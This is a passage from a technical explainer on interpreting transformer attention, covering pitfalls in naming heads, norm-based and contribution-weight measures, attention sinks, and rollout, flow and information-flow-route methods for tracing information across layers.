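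Attention maps therefore carry some information about whether an answer is right, even in code not written for the experiment. At this accuracy, though, they would be unreliable for flagging errors. If a model got 10 per cent of completions wrong and the classifier was right 70 per cent of the time on both correct and incorrect completions, only about one in five of its warnings would point to a real error. The result also doesn't show what went wrong inside the model. Correct and incorrect completions come from different pieces of code, so the classifier may be detecting which lines are easy to complete.

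Katzy et al. also removed the heads that had influenced the classifier most. They tested each setting on 1,000 completions that the model had got right and 1,000 that it had got wrong. The best result was for line endings in the largest model, where removing a small number of heads produced a net gain of 271 correct completions, or 13.6 per cent of the 2,000. The best net gain for text strings was 112. Both figures are the highest among many combinations of task, model and number of heads. Half the test cases were also known errors, so ordinary use would leave less room for improvement.

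Removing too many of these heads made every correct completion wrong and corrected none of the wrong ones. In the smallest model, which has 720 heads, this happened after the researchers removed 100 to 400 heads, depending on the task and how they chose the heads. Performance declined more gradually when they removed random heads.

The gains are hard to explain from the maps, because removing a few heads could help whether their patterns had pointed the classifier towards "correct" or "incorrect". Katzy et al. suggest that several circuits inside the model compete to produce an answer, and that removing a few heads ends the competition while removing many disables the last working circuit. They say this needs more research and present their method as a way to choose which heads to study in detail.

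### How names go wrong

A common mistake is to search hundreds of heads and report the best one without a baseline. Vig and Belinkov's study of GPT-2 small shows why the baseline matters. They measured how much of each head's attention linked words in a dependency relation, and head 11 in layer 4 scored highest, at 0.42. This head attends to the previous token, and in their texts adjacent words had a 42 per cent chance of being in such a relation. Its score was therefore no better than that of a simple rule that always picks the previous word.

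A head can also score best by luck. Suppose 144 heads each have a 50 per cent chance of being right on any example, independently of one another. The best of them will typically score about 69 per cent on 50 examples and about 52 per cent on 5,000. More data reduces this effect of luck but not the advantage of a positional rule, so a claim needs both a large sample and a baseline. Picking heads on one set of inputs and testing them on another is also safer. Park and colleagues picked their heads using 200 pictures and tested them on 8,611 others.

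Another problem is that a head named from a few inputs may score lower on new ones. Wu and colleagues found that 12 heads in a long-context version of Llama 2 7B copied at least part of the needle in every test. Weaker retrieval heads responded only to certain phrases, such as "eating a sandwich", so whether a researcher called them retrieval heads would depend on the needle used.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* that even a name based on averages can mislead. They checked which heads were copying at each step of the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 of the 1,024 heads did so at each step, but 238 did so at least once. They also compared the active heads with a fixed list of the 20 best on average, dividing the number of heads in both sets by the number in either. The result was 0.35. With a list of 100 heads it fell to 0.12, which they took as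 evidence that even a long list misses most of the active heads.

Their figures don't support that last step. With 13 active heads and a list of 100, this measure can't exceed about 0.13, even if all 13 are on the list. A value of 0.12 means that, on average, at least 12 of the 13 were on it. The list of 20 may have missed up to 6 of them. A fixed list can work quite well if it is long enough, but a short one leaves out heads that matter at particular steps.

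The number of inputs needed depends on the head and the task. Park and colleagues compared sample sizes and recovered nearly the same top 20 heads from 5 to 10 pictures as from 200. Repeating the ranking on fresh samples takes little compute and can test any score.

Researchers also go wrong when they assume that a head has only one job. In BERT, head 10 in layer 4 was the best head for four different relations, including adjectives and auxiliary verbs. Olsson and colleagues found that the head with the copying score of 0.20 also helped with translation. When the same sentence appeared in English, French and German, the head attended to the word in the earlier versions matching the next word of the translation. Another induction head was given made-up lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depended on the categories of the two words, and it gave about 65 per cent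 of its attention to earlier lines of the right type.

Both heads pass the test for induction heads, so the name is correct but incomplete. A researcher who had tested them only on random tokens would not have known what else they do, and one who had looked only at translated sentences might have called the first a translation head. A name is easier to check and harder to overinterpret when it appears with the test result, for example "prefix-matching score of 0.85 on repeated random tokens".

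## Why a high attention weight can carry little information

Most of the scores researchers use to name heads come from attention weights alone, so they leave out the value vectors that the weights multiply. These vectors differ in length and direction, and both affect how much a token contributes.

### Length and direction

In the earlier example, the head's weights on the three source tokens were 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Each source $j$ adds its weight times $f(x_j) = x_j W_V W_O$ to the residual stream, where $f(x_j)$ is the transformed value vector, meaning the value vector after the output projection. Suppose the three transformed vectors have lengths of 0.2, 2 and 5.

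| Source | Attention weight | Length of transformed value vector | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.665 | 0.2 | 0.13 |
| Second token | 0.245 | 2 | 0.49 |
| Third token | 0.090 | 5 | 0.45 |

The token with two-thirds of the attention contributes the least. The third token would look faint on an attention map, but it contributes more than three times as much.

Lengths can mislead too, because contributions can cancel. Suppose the second and third vectors point in opposite directions, with the first at right angles to both. The contributions of 0.49 and 0.45 then nearly cancel, leaving only 0.04. The head's output has a length of about 0.14 and points mostly in the direction of the first token, which ranked last by length. Setting either the second or the third vector to zero would change the output a great deal, but setting both to zero would hardly change it. How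 much a token matters can therefore depend on which other tokens' vectors are kept.

### Norm-based analysis

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of each contribution instead of its weight. They called this norm-based analysis, because a vector's norm is its length:

$$\|a_{ij}\, f(x_j)\| = a_{ij}\,\|f(x_j)\|$$

Since the weight is just a number, the method amounts to multiplying each column of the attention map by one length. For each head, it needs only one extra number per source token. (BERT adds a bias to its value vectors, so there $f(x_j)$ is $(x_j W_V + b_V)W_O$.)

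The researchers ran BERT-base on 992 sequences from Clark and colleagues' data. Each sequence has two consecutive Wikipedia paragraphs, with a classification token at the start and a separator token after each paragraph. They first checked whether the lengths vary enough to matter. In the average head, the standard deviation of the lengths was 22 per cent of their mean. In the most variable head, lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

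Clark and colleagues found that separators receive very large attention weights. Kobayashi and colleagues later found the same pattern, but the separators generally contributed little. They also measured the rank correlation between weight and vector length, which ranges from −1 (opposite orderings) to 1 (identical orderings).

| Source token | Rank correlation between weight and length |
|---|---|
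| Separator | −0.69 |
| Classification token | −0.34 |
| Comma or full stop | −0.25 |
| Any other token | −0.06 |

The larger the weight on a separator, the shorter its vector tends to be, so the two largely offset each other. This contradicts the view that BERT draws heavily on separators and supports Clark and colleagues' earlier idea that a head attends to separators when it has nothing useful to add. They had noticed that changing the weights on separators made little difference to BERT's predictions, as you would expect if the vectors behind those weights are short.

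Common words also tend to have shorter vectors than rare words (the rank correlation between rarity and vector length is 0.75), but rarity has almost no relation to attention weight (0.06). A map of BERT's attention weights therefore does not show that common words contribute less.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested their method on a task with known answers. They trained a German-to-English translation model and used its attention to work out which German word each English word came from. Word pairings based on weighted lengths matched human annotations better than pairings based on attention weights.

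In newer models, several heads often share one value matrix, so the method must be adapted. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) derives a version that repeats the shared matrix for each head and pairs it with that head's own part of the output matrix.

### Adding direction

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, add direction to weight and length. If $o_i$ is the head's output at position $i$, the contribution weight of source $j$ is

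$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\, a_{ij} f(x_j)\rangle}{\|o_i\|^2} = a_{ij}\,\frac{\|f(x_j)\|}{\|o_i\|}\,\cos\big(o_i, f(x_j)\big)$$

This measures how far each contribution points in the direction of the final output. The contribution weights in a row sum to one, and a negative weight means that the token's contribution points away from the output. In the example where two vectors nearly cancel, the three weights are 0.92, 1.00 and −0.92, calculated from the unrounded attention weights. The negative weight shows the cancellation, which cannot be seen from the vectors' lengths.

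To compare the measures, the researchers zeroed the transformed value vectors of the tokens that scored highest on each measure, in every layer of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and recorded how much worse each model became at predicting text. Removing the tokens with the highest contribution weights hurt prediction the most, followed by those with the highest weighted lengths and then those with the highest raw attention weights. The main comparison did not zero attention sinks, because that would have confounded the results, so the ranking applies to ordinary tokens.

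### Attention sinks

BERT's separator tokens are attention sinks. In models with a causal mask, the usual sink is the first token, which is often a start token with no meaning of its own. This sink appears on the attention map as a bright vertical stripe.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, measure how common such stripes are with the sink rate. For a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads and a text of $T$ tokens,

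$$\text{sink rate} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l,h}\mathbf{1}\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} a_{i1}^{l,h} > 0.3\right)$$

where the bold 1 equals one if the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. The sink rate is thus the share of heads whose average weight on the first token exceeds 0.3.

Very short texts inflate this measure because early positions have few tokens to attend to. Even a head that spreads its attention evenly would count as having a sink on a text of nine tokens or fewer, but it would average only 0.07 on a text of 64 tokens.

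A sink rate is also hard to interpret without the threshold and the length of the text. With a stricter threshold of 0.8, Barbero and colleagues found strong sinks in 46 per cent of heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 73 per cent in the 70B model and 78 per cent in the 405B model. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) used the 0.3 threshold on texts of up to 64 tokens and obtained a sink rate of 94 per cent for the 8B model.

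Barbero and colleagues also report that almost 80 per cent of all attention goes to the first token in a typical Llama 405B prompt. This share of attention is only coincidentally close to the 78 per cent of heads with strong sinks. Most of the brightness on an unfiltered map of such a model carries no information about the text. Sinks also distort attention rollout, a method that combines maps from several layers.

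### What sinks do for a model

Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks limit mixing between tokens. Mixing repeated over many layers can make the hidden states too similar to tell apart. The researchers derive an upper limit on how much a small change to one token can affect another token's final hidden state. The limit depends on the product of the attention weights along each path between the two tokens, summed over all paths. With a causal mask, the first position receives nothing from later tokens, so attention weight on it cannot spread a change from one later token to another.

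They tested this in Gemma 7B by changing a single word, for example "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further through the hidden states when the start token was absent. This result is suggestive, but removing the start token can disrupt a model in other ways. In a small model they had trained with the start token always first, removing it raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

Their training experiments, which avoid that problem, compared models of about 120 million parameters trained on the same amount of text but with different context lengths. Models trained on 128-token contexts developed almost no sinks, while those trained on longer contexts developed many, with similar prediction losses. This fits the argument, since longer contexts allow more mixing, but long contexts might also favour sinks for other reasons.

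Inside a single head, a sink acts like a volume control. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) points out that a head's output can't be longer than the weighted sum of its value vectors' lengths. If most of the weight falls on a very short vector, the output has to be small. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, write this as a gate. When the first token's value vector is close to zero,

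$$\sum_{j} a_{ij} f(x_j) \approx (1-a_{i1}) \sum_{j>1} \tilde a_{ij} f(x_j), \qquad \tilde a_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{1-a_{i1}}$$

In the three-token example, if the first vector were exactly zero, the output would be a mixture of 73 per cent of the second vector and 27 per cent of the third, scaled down to about a third. A plot that leaves out the first token and rescales the other weights shows the mixture but not how much the head has scaled it down.

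Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to the start token otherwise. The start token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head adds very little unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

Some newer models have a built-in substitute for sinks. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models add a learned term to the softmax denominator, so the weights on the actual tokens can sum to less than one. Qwen3-Next multiplies each head's output by a separate gate. Fu and colleagues show maps from both models that lack the usual stripe. But in a gated model, a bright cell can contribute almost nothing if the gate is nearly closed, so the gate values should be shown with the map.

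### Massive activations and the origin of sinks

A head must be able to recognise the first token to attend to it in almost any text. In many models, massive activations, which are extremely large entries in a hidden state, help it do this. According to *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026), there are typically fewer than ten of them, and they are a few orders of magnitude larger than the other entries. They also distort similarity scores between hidden states.

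Peng and colleagues traced the process in Llama 3.1 8B. The first position attends only to itself, so its attention output comes from one token rather than a blend of several. Without a start token, the attention output in the first layer had a length of 0.87 at the first position and 0.59 at the 65th. The feed-forward blocks amplify this difference, and after two layers the first position holds a very long vector that points in nearly the same direction regardless of the text.

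*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains that the normalisation before each attention block then turns such a vector into a nearly constant input, so the first token's key is almost the same in every prompt. Heads whose queries match that key develop a sink.

The order in which massive activations and attention sinks appear supports this account. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found that massive activations appear suddenly in one layer of each model and that sinks follow in the next. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and in the same layer in Llama.

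In GPT-2, the high attention weight on the first position depends little on which word is there. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) measured the average weight that tokens in the second half of each text place on the first position in layers 4 to 11, then changed different parts of the model.

| Change to GPT-2 | Average weight on first position |
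|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Set the learned query bias to zero | 0.251 |
| Give the first position the second position's encoding | 0.017 |

GPT-2's attention sink survives when the first token's embedding is removed, but almost disappears without the vector that marks the first position. Ran-Milo and colleagues traced the sink to a learned bias in the queries, the structure of the key matrix, and this position vector as transformed by the first feed-forward block. Other architectures form sinks without one or another of these components, so GPT-2's mechanism isn't universal.

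The start token's role also varies between models. When Peng and colleagues removed it, the sink rate in Llama 3.1 8B fell only from 94 to 89 per cent, and the drop occurred only in the first two layers. In Mistral 7B, the rate fell from 87 to 2 per cent, so whether the software inserts a start token matters much more for an attention map of Mistral.

Massive activations aren't strictly necessary for sinks either. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), a change to training suppressed massive activations but left the sinks in place. Sinks can also occur away from the start of a text. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found them at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 of a long text in a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. These tokens had looked ordinary up to layer 22.

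### Null operation or broadcast

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two computations that produce the same kind of stripe on an attention map. In a null operation, many positions attend to a token whose value vector is close to zero, so the head adds almost nothing. In a broadcast, they attend to a token whose value vector has normal length, and the head adds roughly the same vector to each of them.

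The researchers separate the two with a pair of measurements. The first is the length of the sink's value vector relative to the others. If a head gives a sink at least 90 per cent of the weight but its output is no longer than 5 per cent of the longest value vector, the sink's value vector can't exceed about 17 per cent of the longest one's length. In practice, they found null operations among sinks whose value vectors were less than a fifth of the normal length.

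The second measurement is the stable rank of the head's updates. To compute it, collect the vectors that the head adds at each position as the rows of a matrix $O$, then divide the sum of its squared singular values by the largest one:

$$\text{stable rank}(O) = \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The stable rank of a matrix equals one when every row is a multiple of the same vector. A stable rank close to one, together with a sink whose value vector has normal length, indicates a broadcast.

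Fesser and colleagues trained small models on tasks that required one computation or the other, and each model developed the expected signature. They then applied the measurements to DINOv2, a vision transformer (a model that processes an image as a sequence of patches). In its largest version, null operations occurred mostly in the early and middle layers, and broadcasts mostly in the deeper ones.

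They also changed the sinks' value vectors. For null-operation sinks, zeroing the value vector barely changed the final representations of the image, while replacing it with an ordinary token's vector was much more disruptive. For broadcast sinks, zeroing the vector changed the representations substantially, but replacing it with one from a different image changed them much less. These heads seem to broadcast largely the same information for every image, more like a fixed adjustment than a summary of what the image shows.

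The two roles may be linked, so a method that removes one kind of stripe may leave a model with more of the other. Training a vision transformer with gates on its heads reduced null-operation sinks from 0.25 per image to none, but increased broadcast-like sinks from 0.09 to 3.80.

The pretrained models in this study were all vision transformers, so the cut-off of one-fifth may not suit language models. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) compared the first token's value vector with a typical one in five open-weight language models. The models' median ratios fell between 0.05 and 0.30, some below the cut-off and some above it.

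*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) finds both roles in models that take images and text. It defines a visual sink as an image token outside the object in question that receives at least 100 times its even share of the attention on the image. In four of the models with such sinks, these tokens took 29 to 77 per cent of the attention on the image but supplied only 3 to 16 per cent of the length of the attention output.

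The keys of visual sinks point in nearly the same direction as the key of the text sink. When the researchers removed the component in that direction from the visual sinks' keys, the attention went back to the text sink. Accuracy changed by at most three points, but the attention map changed much more. In InternVL3.5-8B, the most-attended image token was never on the object the question asked about before the edit, but was on it for 72 per cent of images afterwards.

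In most of Gemma-4's layers, a position can attend only to a limited stretch of recent tokens, so the question tokens cannot attend to the text sink. A few image tokens take its place, but their value vectors have ordinary length and dominate the attention output. Someone who learned from the other models to ignore such stripes would miss most of what these layers pass on.

### Zeroing the first token's value

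If a sink's value vector is unimportant, setting it to zero should do no harm. Fu and colleagues tested this in two Qwen3 models by zeroing the first token's value vector, either in every head or only in heads that gave that token more than 75 per cent of their attention on average.

| Model and test | No change | Zeroed in all heads | Zeroed only in strong sink heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, average of nine tests | 70.36 | 64.10 | 70.38 |
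| Qwen3-8B, MMLU (exam questions) | 75.42 | 50.27 | 75.46 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.64 | 87.57 | 87.87 |
| Qwen3-14B, average of nine tests | 66.91 | 65.90 | 67.09 |

The last column is good evidence for null operations, because the model does not need the first token's value vector in heads that attend mostly to that token.

Fu and colleagues also call the drop from zeroing all heads "negligible". This is roughly fair for the 14B model, which loses one point on average, but the 8B model loses six points on average and 25 on MMLU. Zeroing only the strong sink heads did no damage, so the first token's value could be ignored where its weight was large but must matter in some of the heads that attend to it less.

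### Sinks that carry information

Attention sinks can also help detect false information in a model's answers. In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) gave every token a sink score, the average weight it receives from later positions, and fed the highest scores from each head to a simple classifier. Across four models and seven sets of questions, the classifier did better than other attention-based detectors in most cases.

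The classifier relied mainly on sinks with long value vectors, even though its only input was attention weights. The strongest sink was almost always in the prompt, but weaker sinks, which also helped the classifier, were often in the model's answer. The researchers acknowledge that this association doesn't show that sinks cause errors. It does suggest that discarding every sink before studying a map can remove a useful signal.

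Even short vectors can matter. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) studies language models that also process sound and video. It reports that removing the dominant entries of sink keys lowered performance on two tests, although the keys were very short. Turning the heads' outputs towards the sink's value vector improved performance.

The direction of sink value vectors may explain part of their effect. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* finds that these vectors point slightly away from other value vectors, so attending to a sink subtracts a little from what the other tokens contribute. Cunningham and Muça Cirone conclude that sinks actively suppress the small contributions that build up when a head attends weakly to many tokens. If so, "null operation" is only an approximation, because a sink slightly changes the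 head's output even when its value vector is short.

### Checking a map for sinks

The first step is to find each head's sinks by averaging every column of its attention map over several unrelated texts. The first column alone isn't enough, since sinks can appear in the middle of a text. Using only the second half of each text's rows, as Ran-Milo and colleagues did, keeps the early positions from inflating the averages. A column that stays bright across the texts is probably a sink. Sinks in the middle of a text may move from one text to the next, so the way to check for them is to compare a token's key with that of the first token. If the two point in nearly the same direction, as they did for Zhang and colleagues' visual sinks, the token is probably a sink too.

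The next step is to plot the weighted value lengths, $a_{ij}\|f(x_j)\|$, beside the weights, using separate colour scales because the lengths don't sum to one. If a stripe fades in the second map, the head is probably performing a null operation for those positions, and the remaining cells are a better guide to what it contributes. If the stripe stays bright, it helps to compute the stable rank of the head's updates. A value near one points to a broadcast, and replacing the sink's vector with one from another input will show whether the broadcast depends on the content.

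The next step is to check direction with contribution weights. Large weights of opposite sign mean that tokens are cancelling one another, so the lengths of their vectors overstate their effect on the output. Heads in the same layer can also cancel one another, so Cunningham and Muça Cirone define another version that replaces $o_i$ with the output of the whole attention block. This version shows whether a token that dominates one head still matters once the other heads are included.

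## Tracing information across several layers

Attention weights, weighted lengths and contribution weights each describe a single layer. Beyond the first layer, the token names on a map label hidden states that earlier heads have mixed. If a head in layer 8 puts most of its weight on the column labelled "cat", it draws mostly on the hidden state at that position, which may by then depend on the whole sentence. To find out which input words reached a late layer, a researcher has to combine its map with the maps of the layers below.

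### How much of a word stays at its position

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in BERT-base, using 408 examples with an average of 58 tokens. For every hidden state, they computed how strongly it responds to a small change in each input token, then divided by the total to get shares:

$$c_{ij}^{l} = \frac{\|\partial x_j^{l} / \partial x_i^{0}\|}{\sum_k \|\partial x_j^{l} / \partial x_k^{0}\|}$$

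Here $c_{ij}^{l}$ is the share of input token $i$ in the hidden state at position $j$ after layer $l$. The median share of a position's own token was 30.6 per cent after the first layer, 14.4 per cent after the sixth and 10.7 per cent after the twelfth. An even split among 58 tokens would give each 1.7 per cent, so a position's own token still contributes far more than a typical other token. But in the last two layers, some other token had the largest share at 30 per cent of positions.

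A word can still be recovered from the hidden state at its position even when it contributes only a small share of that state. Brunner and colleagues also trained a linear map from the last layer's hidden states back to the input embeddings. For 93 per cent of positions, the closest match in the sentence was the correct token. A column label in a late layer therefore usually names the word that can be recovered from that position, but it leaves out most of what the hidden state depends on.

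These figures are for an early encoder with 12 layers and no causal mask. They are best read as a first demonstration of mixing, since the amounts may be quite different in a modern language model.

### Attention rollout

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways of combining maps using only the attention weights. The simpler one, attention rollout, treats each weight as the proportion of a hidden state that comes from a given source.

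The first step is to average each layer's maps over its heads, which gives a matrix $\bar A^{l}$. The next is to mix this matrix half and half with the identity matrix $I$, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The identity stands for the residual stream, which carries each position's own state forward. The last step is to multiply the mixed matrices, starting from the first layer:

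$$\hat A^{l} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bar A^{l} + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R^{l} = \hat A^{l} R^{l-1}, \qquad R^{0} = I$$

Each entry of $R^{l}$ is a sum over all the paths between an input token and a position in layer $l$. Each path contributes the product of the weights along it.

Suppose a model with a causal mask processes three tokens, and two successive layers both have the attention rows (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). After averaging with the identity matrix, the rows are (1, 0, 0), (0.25, 0.75, 0) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6). The last position in the second layer draws on all three positions of the first layer, each of which has its own mixture of input tokens.

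| Position read by the second layer | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (weight 0.3) | 0.3 × 1 = 0.300 | 0 | 0 |
| Second (weight 0.1) | 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 | 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 | 0 |
| Third (weight 0.6) | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.180 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.060 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.360 |
| Total | 0.505 | 0.135 | 0.360 |

The second layer's map gives the second and third tokens equal weights of 0.2. Rollout gives the third token more than twice the second token's share, mainly because the residual stream carries the third token forward at its own position.

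Rollout depends on strong assumptions. It ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward blocks. By convention, it also gives attention and the residual connection equal weight, although in a real layer the attention block may add a vector much shorter or longer than the hidden state.

### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema's second method, attention flow, treats the same mixed weights as link capacities, like the widths of pipes. For each input token, an algorithm finds the most flow that can pass between that token and the chosen position without exceeding any link's capacity. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest link, and paths that share a link have to share its capacity.

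In the example, the first token reaches the last position by three paths, whose narrowest links are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3, so its flow is 0.7. The second token's flow is 0.2 and the third's is 0.6. The three flows add up to 1.5 rather than 1, so they are not shares of a total. Each flow is the amount that could pass from that token to the last position if no other token used the network.

Flow is also much slower to compute. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow.

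Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, point out another difficulty. When the algorithm handles all the input tokens at once, the total flow is fixed but can often be divided among the tokens in more than one way. In the example, the total flow into the last position is 1, and the third token could supply anything from 0.2 to 0.6 of it. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a penalty term that singles out one solution. They also propose capacities that combine each attention weight with its gradient, which measures how much the model's output would change if the weight changed slightly. The method works only for encoder models, and in their tests on text classifiers, one version of it beat earlier methods in most comparisons.

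### How well rollout and flow match other measures

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on their own small encoder, which had 6 layers of 8 heads and predicted whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should be singular to agree with "key". They compared the classification token's attention scores with two other measures of each word's importance. The first, blank-out, replaces a word with an unknown-word token and records how much the probability of the right answer changes. The second uses the gradient of the output with respect to the word. The table gives average rank correlations over 2,000 sentences.

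| Compared with | Raw attention, layer 1 | Raw attention, layer 6 | Rollout, layer 6 | Flow, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank-out | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Gradients | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

In the last layer, both methods agree with blank-out far better than raw attention does. But the raw map of the first layer, where the columns still stand for words, does almost as well as rollout on both measures. For this model, much of the benefit of rollout came from correcting errors caused by reading a late layer.

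The advantage also shrank on another task. In a DistilBERT model trained to classify sentences by sentiment, the last-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, so none of the three was very useful. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) criticises the original tests for relying on importance scores from the same network and for comparing the methods only with raw attention.

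Another limitation of rollout is that it computes the same set of shares for a given input, whichever answer the researcher wants to explain. Mondal and Jagtap (2026) write in *In Transformer We Trust?* that when an image classifier is given a picture of two animals, rollout tends to highlight both, even if the model's prediction concerns only one.

### When the first token is a sink

Suppose the first token in the three-token example is an attention sink with a value vector of zero. Rollout still gives it 50.5 per cent of the last position, although it has contributed nothing. If you exclude it and rescale the rest, the second token has 27 per cent and the third 73 per cent.

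More layers make the error worse. If all 12 layers of a model had the weights in the example, rollout would give the first token 98 per cent. Even without a sink, if every position spread its attention evenly over the tokens it could see, the first token would end up with 94 per cent after 12 layers. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) traces this bias to the causal mask. Since the first position receives nothing from later ones, any share that reaches it in a rollout stays there.

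The same thing happens in GPT-2. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* reports products of its head-averaged maps for texts of 128 tokens. Without the identity matrix, the first token held nearly all the weight by about layer 8. With the identity matrix included, as in rollout, the final matrix was still only 0.41 away (in spectral norm) from one with all the weight on the first token, so the first token's share, averaged over the 128 positions, was at least 96 per cent. A rollout of GPT-2 therefore shows very little about the other tokens unless the researcher corrects for the first one.

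Abnar and Zuidema warned that both of their methods would favour early tokens in models with a causal mask, and recommended adjusting for the number of tokens each position can see. That would reduce the bias due to the mask, but it wouldn't show that a sink's value vector is short unless the calculation also included the value vectors.

### What a chain of weights can support

Multiplying weights along paths does have a mathematical justification, though a limited one. It comes from the upper limit that Barbero and colleagues put on one token's influence over another. Written with the same derivative as Brunner and colleagues' shares, the limit for a model with $L$ layers is

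$$\left\|\frac{\partial x_j^{L}}{\partial x_i^{0}}\right\| \;\le\; C^{L} \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \;\prod_{\text{steps } q \to p} w_{pq}^{l}, \qquad w_{pq}^{l} = \sum_h a_{pq}^{l,h} + \delta_{pq}$$

where $\delta_{pq}$ is 1 when a path stays at the same position and 0 otherwise. The constant $C$ covers the most that any layer's value, output and feed-forward blocks can enlarge a change. (The theorem as printed divides $\delta_{pq}$ by the number of heads, but the proof then adds it once per head, which comes to 1.)

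With a single head, $w$ is twice the mixed weight that rollout uses. In the two-layer example, the sums over paths for the three tokens are therefore 2.02, 0.54 and 1.44, four times their rollout shares. With more heads, the bound gives attention more weight relative to the residual stream than rollout does.

The safest conclusion is that information can't have moved between two positions when no path connects them. If each layer lets a position attend only to the four tokens before it, then after three layers no information from more than 12 tokens back can have reached it. This holds whatever the weights are, because a masked position supplies neither a key nor a value.

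Small path sums are weaker evidence. They limit a token's influence only if $C^{L}$ is modest, and a $C$ of 2 over 32 layers gives a factor of about 4 billion. Large path sums show even less, since an upper limit doesn't show how much influence there was. The vectors along the path may be short or cancel one another, so a token with a larger path sum may have less influence than one with a smaller sum, and the bound is too loose to rank the words in a sentence.

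Barbero and colleagues also hold the attention weights fixed by assuming that queries and keys don't depend on the values, because the algebra would otherwise become very messy. In a real model, changing a word also changes its key and any later queries and keys that depend on it, so heads may attend to different places. In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the third token received 9 per cent of the attention. If a replacement word raised that token's score to 4, it would receive 84 per cent.

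Induction heads depend on this kind of influence. In the "Aunt Sally" text, changing the first "Aunt" to "Uncle" could make the head attend elsewhere, and the bound doesn't limit that effect. A chain of weights only traces what passed through the attention pattern, so it can't show which words produced the pattern.

### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, also trace paths through a network, but they score each link by the vector that passes along it. A hidden state is a sum of vectors: the previous state at that position, the feed-forward output, and one term $a_{ij} f(x_j)$ for each head and source token. If $x = y_1 + \dots + y_m$, the importance of $y_k$ is

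$$\text{importance}(y_k, x) = \frac{p_k}{\sum_n p_n}, \qquad p_k = \max\big(\|x\|_1 - \|x - y_k\|_1,\; 0\big)$$

where $\|x\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The score $p_k$ is how much this sum shrinks when $y_k$ is taken away. A sink with a very short value vector therefore gets an importance close to zero, however large its attention weight.

Suppose the three vectors are (3, 1), (1, 1) and (0, −1), which add up to (4, 1). The absolute entries of the total sum to 5. Without the first vector they sum to 1, and without the second they sum to 3, so the scores are 4 and 2. Without the third they sum to 6, so its score is zero. The importances are 67, 33 and 0 per cent, even though removing the third vector would double the second entry of the hidden state. The method can therefore miss a component that mainly subtracts from what the others have written. Such a component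 would have a negative contribution weight.

To extract a route, the algorithm starts from the final hidden state used for a prediction. It keeps every incoming link whose importance exceeds a threshold (0.01 to 0.04 in the published examples), follows those links down to the states they come from, and repeats until it reaches the input. The algorithm needs only one run of the model. Like the path-sum bound, it treats the attention weights as constants.

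### Routes in Llama 2

Ferrando and Voita applied the scores to 1,000 ordinary sentences in Llama 2 7B. They defined head types by contributions instead of attention weights. A head counted as a previous-token head if it put more than half of its influence on the preceding token in at least 70 per cent of cases. Nearly all of these heads were by far the most important in their layers. In the lower layers, heads that join the pieces of a split word were also among the most important.

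Other heads mattered only for certain kinds of text. Some of the most important heads for addition were among the least important for ordinary sentences. The heads for addition and subtraction largely overlapped, but a few were active for only one.

The routes also showed that, in most layers, the first full stop in a text acted like a start token for later tokens, and the hidden state at its position took almost nothing from any attention or feed-forward block. This happened even when the full stop didn't end a sentence, as in "St. Thomas".

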